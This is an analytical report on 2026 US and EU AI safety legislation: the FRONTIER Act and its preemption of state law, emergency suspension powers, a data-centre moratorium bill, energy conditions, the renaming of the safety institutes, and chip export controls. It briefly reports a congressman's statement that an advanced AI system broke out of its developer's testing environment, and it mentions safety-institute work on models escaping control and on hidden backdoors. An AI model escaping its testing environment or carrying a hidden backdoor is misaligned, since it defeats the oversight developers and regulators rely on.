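On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader one. The same six members sponsored both bills, so a change in sponsors can't explain the difference between the texts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the new terms.

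| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Duties on developers for frontier-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None listed in the summary |
| Continuous outside assessment | All large frontier developers | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
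| Power to stop a model | No clear consequence if an assessor finds precautions inadequate | Commerce secretary may restrict or suspend it |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal law | No channel for reporting violations of the act |
| Cyber-threat sharing | Extended to fiscal 2035 | Not included |

The July bill contained the narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers that Bullock had wanted. The training-data and watermarking laws no longer appeared to be at risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions, according to Capitol Releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, crediting input from researchers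 and civil society groups.

The most important addition was the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or even internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the courts, but each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

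Industry would also have benefited from this power. The bill made it the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock explains that a company might value this because in June the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether, without due process. The bill's predictable procedure and deadlines were a concession to developers as well as a safeguard.

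The separate bill narrowed or dropped some protections. Fewer companies would have needed a continuous outside assessment, although large developers below the new threshold would still have faced a yearly audit. Bullock had called the June draft's whistleblower section a serious defect because it did not cover employees who warned about dangers that broke no law. The sponsors removed the section instead of fixing it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the removal and to the preemption that remained.

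The missing expiry date may matter more than it seems. The June draft's preemption, like the one in Ball's proposal, would have expired after three years, so industry would have had to ask Congress for an extension and safety advocates could have bargained again. A narrower but permanent preemption would not give them that second chance. Whether it is a better trade depends on how good the federal rules are from the fourth year on.

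Unbundling may not explain the stronger clauses, because events outside Congress also changed that month. Representative Houchin, a Republican sponsor, noted in the July statement that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The July text does show that the sponsors could drop the education, labour and cybersecurity parts without losing any member of their group, so the agreement among these six, at least, did not depend on those parts.

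### The case for one national standard

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the view of preemption's supporters that a single standard would reduce fragmentation and help innovation. Following many sets of rules is a real burden where states disagree, as they do about hiring software or chatbots, but the burden is much smaller for frontier safety. Bullock finds the transparency rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical, so a developer that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the others.

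A better argument is that states can't enforce these rules well. xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and California has no realistic way to require a better one. Illinois requires audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and set a minimum quality for what companies publish. It could also, in principle, draw on intelligence agencies and security experts that no state has.

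This is a strong case for a federal law, but not by itself for preemption, because Congress could set a federal floor and let states require more. To justify a ceiling, supporters must also argue that stricter state rules would do harm. Their argument is that developers won't train a separate model for California, so its legislature can in effect make policy for the whole country, even though people in other states don't elect it.

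Defenders of state AI laws reply that the states acted while Congress stalled. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that state legislators had served as a backstop, and that the June draft turned the state floor into a federal ceiling. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. This gives Carson some support, because California had begun to build on its own part of what supporters of the federal draft thought only the federal government could supply.

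A federal rule also does little if officials don't use it, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had shown scepticism about AI safety. If Congress has cancelled the state laws and officials don't use the federal power, nothing replaces those laws.

Both sides claim public support. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports surveys in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken their state's AI laws on catastrophic risk. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the draft, published the surveys, and few people will say they support efforts to "weaken" such laws. If the surveys had asked about replacing several state laws with one stronger federal law, most respondents might well have supported it.

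### September 2026, when separate bills stalled too

On 10 September, after a summer of incidents, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later, Stan (2026) described the Senate negotiators' draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

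A duty of care and a power to block releases go far beyond what anyone had offered in 2025, but a coalition of safety, consumer and good-government groups asked for more in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups wanted, at a minimum, binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. They also warned senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

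One of the signatories was the Alliance for Secure AI. In June its chief executive had said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, which left room to accept some preemption in exchange for federal protections. By September the group was asking for no federal ceiling on state rules. It seems to have raised the minimum it would accept, and Governor Pritzker had signed Illinois's SB 315 in the meantime. But the letter focuses on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, so alarm over frontier models probably influenced the group at least as much as the Illinois law did.

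Safety bills without preemption did no better, which suggests that preemption was not the only obstacle. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The blocked bills are weaker evidence than they seem, because fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally requires every senator's consent. One objection is enough to stop a bill that has a comfortable majority. The failures show that a standalone safety rule can fail, but not that these rules would have lost an ordinary vote or done better in a package.

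The White House is a more likely cause of the deadlock than the form of the bills. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". At the end of the month he signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, under which participating companies promise internal controls and independent external auditors. He seems to prefer voluntary promises, and he can veto a narrow bill as easily as a large one.

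The accord also created another alternative to legislation. Companies that had agreed to hire auditors could ask why Congress needed to require it. The coalition had already answered this argument in its letter, saying that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

### Preemption drops out

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Four months earlier, advocates had been comparing federal proposals with state law. Now they could also compare them with the FRONTIER Act, which made a weaker bill harder to present as progress.

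On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. Two other proposals followed within about two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

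The bills differ in how far they go. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and like Trahan's bill it relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start only 18 months after the act became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

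If Republican support depended on preempting state laws, a bill without preemption should lose Republicans. Consistent with this, Obernolte, who co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. But the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, even though it is stricter than Trahan's bill and doesn't override stronger state laws either. Each example involves only one member, so both are weak evidence.

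The Democrats' victory in November probably explains the change better than any argument about federalism. Trahan could expect her party to control both chambers from January, so she had less need to make concessions to win a Republican co-sponsor. The bill might change once it needs 60 votes in the Senate and a president's signature, and preemption would be the obvious concession to offer again.

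None of the three proposals has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. SB 53 will still be in force then, and RAISE and SB 315 will have just taken effect.

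## What happens when safety rules are joined to climate and energy conditions

Safety advocates in Congress might have had to accept preemption to get a federal law. By contrast, sponsors add climate and energy conditions to AI bills in the hope that people who want clean power or lower electricity bills will vote for the AI rules as part of the package. But the conditions may also turn opponents of climate policy against the bills, and a government that cancels the climate conditions may cancel the safety rules too.

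### What electricity has to do with safety

Data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to double by 2030, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator. Some of that power goes into training models. More capable models have generally needed more computation, so energy use and capability tend to rise together. The energy *E* that a training run consumes is roughly

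*E* = *C* × *P* / *R*

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* is the power that each chip draws, including its share of cooling, and *R* is the number of useful operations it performs per second. Suppose a developer trains a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, on chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts. The run takes about 7 million chip-hours and 9.7 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 900 American homes use in a year. A 20-megawatt data centre could supply that in about twenty days.

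A duty to report a site's electricity use would help safety regulators find places where someone could train a frontier model, but electricity use is only a rough guide to risk. Chips that were twice as efficient would halve the energy needed to train a model without making it any safer. Meter readings don't show whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions, and a developer can divide one training run among several sites.

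A model trained on solar power has the same capabilities and poses the same dangers as the same model trained on coal power. Joining a clean-power condition to a safety rule is therefore a political tactic, however good the condition is as climate policy.

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a survey of eleven jurisdictions, finds that environmental rules mostly apply to facilities instead of models, and that few places outside the EU require energy disclosure specific to AI. A regulator can learn from a facility's reports that it has a large amount of computing power, but not which model it is running.

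### The AI Act's energy duties

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the AI Act that put safety and energy duties for foundation models in the same article. The article required developers to test the models and reduce their risks, including risks to the environment, and to design them to use less energy (European Parliament, 2023).

Other articles extended the environmental duties to high-risk systems. These would have had to record their energy consumption and make it possible to calculate their environmental impact over their whole life. *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023), from the marketing association FEDMA, shows that Parliament's negotiators had already agreed on this clause in May. Organisations using most high-risk systems would also have had to assess the likely harm to the environment before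 using them.

| Duty in Parliament's text, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the energy use of foundation models | Standards bodies to work on energy-efficient development | Made voluntary |
| Build models so that their energy use can be measured and logged | Document the model's known or estimated energy use | Narrowed |
| Log the energy use of high-risk systems | No equivalent duty | Removed |
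| Assess environmental harm before using a high-risk system | Impact assessment no longer covers the environment | Removed |
| Identify and reduce the risks of every foundation model | Only for models that pose systemic risk | Narrowed |
| Evaluate every foundation model | Only for models that pose systemic risk | Narrowed |

The main binding energy clause in the final Act is a line in an annex on technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council (2024) require developers to state the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", and let those who don't know it use information about computing resources instead. The same annex already requires developers to document those resources, for example as a number of operations. A regulator could therefore roughly estimate energy use from them, as in the calculation above, even without the energy clause.

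Developers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they need not publish it. The Green Software Foundation calls this requirement the most concrete environmental obligation in the Act. Breaking it can bring the same fines as breaking the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. Models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt. The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability. By August 2028, the Commission must report on whether energy-efficient model development needs further measures, possibly binding ones.

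The energy clause became weaker again when the Commission's experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Commission about a last-minute exemption that let companies avoid disclosing energy data, which he thought violated the Act.

The energy and safety duties were both weakened between 2023 and 2024, but the energy duties were weakened more. Developers of the most capable models must still test them and reduce the risks, but no developer has to reduce a model's energy use. Both kinds of duty came from the same article and went through the same negotiations, so one could evidently survive without the other. Trilogue records are too sparse to show who gave up the energy duties or what they received in return.

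Losing the duty Parliament proposed to reduce energy use may matter less than it seems, because the duty would have started only after the relevant technical standards were published, and the Act's other standards have been very late. But EU law on data centres has not made up for this loss. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) criticises that law for lacking binding targets for efficiency and renewable energy.

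### Biden's terms for federal land

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), included both a clean-power condition and a model-evaluation condition in the lease.

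A company would have had to obtain enough new clean power to cover all of the data centre's electricity use hour by hour, so it could not have bought extra solar power at noon to offset gas power at night. Nuclear plants counted as clean, as did fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

The company would also have had to sign an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations to assess national-security and other significant risks. The agreement would have covered models the company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. A separate condition required security standards to protect the models from theft. But the order set no minimum level of safety for models and gave officials no power to stop a release. The departments could also leave out a condition they thought inconsistent with the public interest.

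In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) presented the order as a way to build AI infrastructure quickly and speed up the clean energy transition without new costs for families. The order offered companies federal land and faster permits in return for accepting its conditions. A company that could find a private site did not need to accept them, so the strength of the conditions depended on demand for federal land.

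President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 with a single sentence in its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order still offers federal land, and adds loans, grants and tax incentives. It lists gas turbines and coal equipment among the projects that can qualify, and sets no conditions on clean power or model evaluation. Construction under Biden's order was due to start in January 2026, so its terms never applied to a working data centre.

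Trump would probably have removed the land order's safety evaluation condition even if it had not been joined to a climate condition. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety was not tied to clean power, and Trump cancelled it on his first day in office. The land order lasted six months longer.

Parts of the package later returned separately as voluntary measures, but the clean-power condition did not. Trump's AI Action Plan, published on the day he revoked Biden's order, kept the testing of frontier models for national-security risks as a task for the renamed AI Safety Institute. Biden had also required companies to pay for the power and transmission their sites needed. In March 2026, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) called on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all of their energy. Seven companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tran's *How AI Data Centers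 Are Shaping Politics* (2026).

### The moratorium bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that ties safety, labour and climate together much more tightly than Biden's order did. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, companies could not build AI data centres, or upgrade existing ones, until Congress had passed laws to "ensure" all of the following:

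- **AI products.** Federal officials review and approve them before release, to make sure that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- **Workers.** Policies prevent AI from displacing them, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies.
- **Data centres.** New sites do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

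One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The moratorium covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with certain kinds of dense or liquid-cooled equipment. It also covers upgrades, so companies could not fill their old buildings with new chips, though they could keep using the chips they had.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts safety first, describing the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Stopping data center construction would limit computing power, so the ban is substantively connected to frontier safety. Wealth sharing and union jobs are not, although the sponsors would probably say that the same companies cause the problems that all these measures address.

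Congress could still pass the approval rule by itself, but that would not end the moratorium, so industry would gain nothing by agreeing to it. Suppose the moratorium costs industry 6, pre-release approval costs 2, the worker policies cost 3 and the data-centre conditions cost 2. Industry would accept any two of these three to end the moratorium, because no pair costs more than 5. All three together cost 7, so industry would rather accept the moratorium and campaign for its repeal. Requiring all three can therefore prevent a deal that would have included the approval rule.

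If the conditions cost industry less than the moratorium, the same requirement would help the safety rule by giving industry a reason to support pre-release approval, which it would otherwise oppose.

A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind the next one. But the bill would change who has to bargain. Supporters of a safety law now usually have to win over some of the 41 senators who can block it, whereas once a moratorium was in force, its opponents would have to offer something to the 41 who could block its repeal. To pass the moratorium, the sponsors would first need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign, or enough votes to override a veto. A coalition that large could probably pass pre-release approval directly.

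The bill would apply the same all-or-nothing test to other countries by banning exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The EU would probably fail, since the AI Act doesn't require official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. A country could have stricter safety rules than the United States and still lose access to American chips because its labour or climate laws weren't comparable.

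Even potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 avoided a direct answer when Axios asked them about Sanders's proposed pause, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

### Looser packages

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a package without this all-or-nothing condition. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) lists the package's subjects as infrastructure, competition and safety, the workforce, and national security. Under the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), data-centre operators would have to report their expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. States would pass the reports to federal agencies, which would publish them each year and could fine operators that gave false information. Congress could enact these reporting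 rules without the rest of the package, or the reverse.

The AI Pact, a pledge for candidates in the 2026 midterms, also covered both AI safety and data centres without making one depend on the other. Signers promised to support mandatory safety reviews for AI models, a dividend for workers, and the right to sue over harm caused by models. They also promised to support bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centres. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, a co-founder, said the organisers drew up the promises by talking to AI safety groups and other political organisations, and that no safety group funded the pledge. They left out a moratorium so that candidates close to labour unions, some of which support data-centre construction, could sign.

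The organisers wanted signers from both parties but had little success at first. More than 15 candidates joined during the campaign, all Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. Osborn described a town hall at which a committed Trump supporter agreed with him completely about AI and data centres, so the pledge may have appealed more to Republican voters than to Republican politicians. Another signer, Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, said that Governor Greg Abbott's temporary moratorium on data centres did too little to protect people. It is too early to tell whether the signers will work as hard for safety reviews as for limits on data centres.

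Some Republicans have also linked AI safety to data centres. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, proposed making data centres liable for chatbots that undermine children's safety. The link is weak in substance, because a data centre's owner may have no control over the chatbots that run there.

### California's separate laws

In September 2026 California adopted AI safety rules and climate and energy conditions in separate laws. Governor Newsom signed the laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors early in the month, and seven laws on data centres' energy and water use on 21 September, as Lau and colleagues report. Neither group of laws had to be combined with the other to pass.

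Separate bills also let a governor accept one rule and reject another. Newsom had signed a bill on data centres' energy use but vetoed one on disclosing their water use, according to Tran. If the legislature had combined the two, Newsom would have had to sign or veto both, because a California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but not individual rules.

California's example does not show that separation is better everywhere. The state constitution limits each law to one subject, so legislators might have had to separate the bills anyway. They could also have traded votes between bills, which would not appear in the text of either. And Democrats hold large majorities in both houses, so sponsors there need extra votes less than members of Congress do. On the climate side, Tran reports that Minnesota's legislature passed a bill requiring very large data centres to use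 at least 65% carbon-free electricity, so a strong clean-power rule can pass without help from AI safety advocates.

### From Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi

International summit statements show what governments are willing to endorse, though they aren't binding. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and said that developers of frontier models had an especially strong responsibility for safety.

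The Paris summit of February 2025 had a much wider agenda. Its statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, listed "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among its priorities and noted that the summit was the first in the series to discuss AI and energy. The statement's safety text was much shorter than Bletchley's. It praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised further work on risks to reliable information, but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm.

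About 60 countries signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so climate was apparently not the obstacle. Its complaint was closer to the safety advocates' fear that a wider agenda leaves less room for security.

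The American reasons are less clear, because the administration gave no detailed public explanation for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and what he saw as too much worry about safety in his Paris speech. Three weeks earlier, the administration had begun to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. It may have disliked both parts of the statement, so removing the climate language might not have been enough to win its signature.

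At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and Britain joined more than 80 countries in endorsing a declaration. It called for secure, trustworthy AI and energy-efficient systems, but relied on voluntary initiatives for both. It had no warning as strong as Bletchley's. The energy language did not stop the United States from endorsing it, perhaps because efficiency saves companies money, while "sustainability" suggests limits on what they can build.

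Climate alone does not explain the weaker safety text. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi also wanted to discuss jobs, investment and access to AI for poorer countries. Each host had its own priorities, and more countries took part. Still, the sequence of summits shows that governments can add subjects to the agenda and end up saying less about catastrophic risk.

### Energy bills and emissions attract different people

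Energy conditions in a package can address household bills or greenhouse gases, and the two attract different supporters. AFP's *Data center backlash scrambles US midterm politics* (2026) describes anger over electricity bills and noise turning Democrats, and a growing number of Republicans, against technology companies. Tran also calls affordability the most immediate concern. In 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points after campaigning largely on electricity costs. Safety advocates would probably gain more Republican supporters from a rule on who pays for the grid than from a condition on emissions. A clean-power condition would mostly attract people who already favour regulation.

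However, it is easier for companies to deal with energy bills separately from AI safety. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge addressed bills without any promise about the safety of AI models. If it works, voters who were angry about their bills may lose interest before safety advocates get anything from the coalition. Companies can also use safety promises to support the data centre construction that the coalition opposes. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (Rozen and Holland, 2026) reports that when AI executives signed Trump's voluntary safety accord in September 2026, they also backed the expansion of data centres.

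The coalition's drawbacks depend on how tightly the drafters tie its demands together. These cases offer little evidence that opponents of climate policy defeated a safety rule that would otherwise have survived, but the AI Act's energy duties did not visibly save any safety duties either. The moratorium bill would let a dispute over wealth sharing hold up the testing of frontier models. A safety group that needs votes could instead support separate energy bills in return for help passing its own. It would have to trust its partners to keep their promise, but a later government could repeal the clean-power rule without touching the safety rule.

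Reporting rules are the best candidates for provisions that serve both safety and climate policy. Warner's proposal would already require operators to tell federal agencies how much electricity they expect a data centre to use, 180 days before it opens. If operators also had to state how many AI chips they planned to install and of what kind, officials could estimate the largest model a company could train there. Climate advocates could use the same figures to check claims about efficiency. Companies would probably object to publishing them, but they could give the chip figures to regulators in confidence.

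## Which safety measures a security agenda keeps

Advocates who want to attach AI safety to national security expect defence and intelligence officials to defend the rules after public alarm fades. But those officials may defend only the rules that deal with threats they already work on, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Rules on discrimination and limits on the military's own use of AI would then need other sponsors.

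### Two safety institutes change their names

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their risks. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

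| Subject | British institute after the change | American institute after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help with cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Models that help make biological or chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Models that escape human control | Kept | Not among the tasks announced in June 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped from joint research a few months earlier |
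| Ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Not a main task before or after | No longer listed |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | New team on criminal misuse | Not listed |
| Rival countries' models | Not listed | Added, including checks for hidden backdoors |

The British institute's original plan included tests for biased output and systemic discrimination. When the government announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's researchers continued to study how chatbots persuade people, so its work was not limited to weapons and hacking.

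American officials began dropping work on fairness before the renaming. In March 2025 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sent outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". That July Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. Officials still wanted to reduce bias, but they now meant political slant in a model's answers, whereas their predecessors had mostly meant unfair treatment of people such as job applicants.

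The arrival of a new president explains much of the American change but not the British one, which a Labour government made four months earlier. However, both governments were courting AI companies at the time, so a wish to seem friendly to industry may have mattered as much as security did.

The narrower remit has a reasonable defence. Britain already has laws against discrimination and regulators to enforce them, while few organisations outside government can safely test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. A small institute should perhaps do the work that few others can. This argument depends on those regulators learning how to test AI models.

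The best evidence for the security route comes from testing AI models for nuclear risks. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The agency and the company also built filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers. This work began under Biden and continued under Trump, which fits the prediction that substantive links outlast a change of coalition, since officials who guard nuclear secrets want the tests to work whoever is president.

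### A narrower kind of testing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and directs security agencies to work with CAISI on a classified benchmark that determines which models qualify. The order deals mainly with cyber risks, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Asia Society notes that it does not cover misinformation, bias and wider harms to society.

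A security agenda may also leave out some catastrophic risks. Asia Society warns that a process designed for cyber defence could miss problems with biosecurity, autonomous behaviour and control of the model. Frontier-safety advocates consider these central concerns, and two of them are national security matters if the model is capable enough. But the National Cyber Director's office played a major part in drafting the order, and its staff mostly protect computer networks. The choice of lead agency can therefore matter as much as the general agenda.

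Secrecy is another drawback. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while they put the order into effect. Some secrecy is justified, because a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can do. But it leaves legislators and voters with less evidence about which models are dangerous. If a safety group relied on both a security ministry and a popular coalition, the ministry would withhold facts that the coalition needs.

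Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction. He told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government needs the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Some people in the industry, by contrast, fear that even voluntary review could become a licensing system.

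### The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order

Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest AI models to tell the US government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

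The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster, running at full theoretical speed, could reach the general threshold in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed it would need about a month. The cluster rule therefore told officials where a company could quickly train a model large enough to report.

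In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act, the national security law Biden had relied on, allows a president to demand such information but does not require it, so Trump could end the reporting duty without asking Congress.

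The rest of Biden's order may have made the reporting rule less likely to survive. Biden had also told agencies to protect civil rights, workers and consumers from AI, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". A separate order on weapons and cyberattacks would have been a less obvious target. Still, I doubt a separate order would have saved a compulsory rule, because Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary even though it covers little except cyberattacks.

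Testing has survived better than the duty to report it. CAISI still evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but any of these companies can now withdraw.

### The defence act for 2026

Congress can help a rule last by writing it into law, and the yearly defence act is the most likely place for a security measure. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Its senior officials must study how advanced AI may develop, including artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of mental work. They must also assess what rival countries are building and propose how the military should adopt and oversee such systems. Their report is due at the end of January 2027.

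The provision creating the committee is one of the few in American law that deal seriously with very advanced AI, and a new president can't abolish the committee by executive order. But the committee has no authority over private developers, so it couldn't stop a company from training and releasing a dangerous model.

The act left out a proposal with much larger consequences for industry. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, passed in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text, which also left out preemption.

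The GAIN AI Act dealt with who gets the chips and set no conditions on their use, so it wasn't a safety provision. Its failure still suggests that a security label can't be relied on to overcome a powerful company's objections. The chip clause probably failed because it threatened Nvidia's sales and the president took Nvidia's side. General reluctance to confront China doesn't explain the result, because the same act restricts American investment in Chinese AI.

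### Chip controls as bargaining items

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, mainly to slow its military and frontier AI. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) find that officials now have three motives for the controls: to deny technology to a rival, keep an industrial lead, and have something to offer in trade negotiations.

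| Date | American decision | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | No public exchange |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Apparently Chinese exports of rare earths, and reportedly a 15% fee on sales |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to firms that blacklisted companies own | China restricted rare earths in response |
| October 2025 | That extension suspended | China suspended its new restrictions for a year |
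| December 2025 | Trump announces sales of the stronger H200 | A 25% fee on sales |
| November 2026 | New curbs on AI chips | No public exchange |

In eight months the administration went from banning the H20 to offering the H200, a chip with about six times the processing performance, for a 25% fee on sales. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm these sales could do to national security, so it is unknown whether the fee would make up for it.

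Rare earths are a more serious reason to bargain, because many industries need them and China supplies most of the world's magnets. Some officials also think selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But Beijing told large technology firms in 2025 to stop buying the H20 chip, so the concession may have been worth less to China than Washington hoped.

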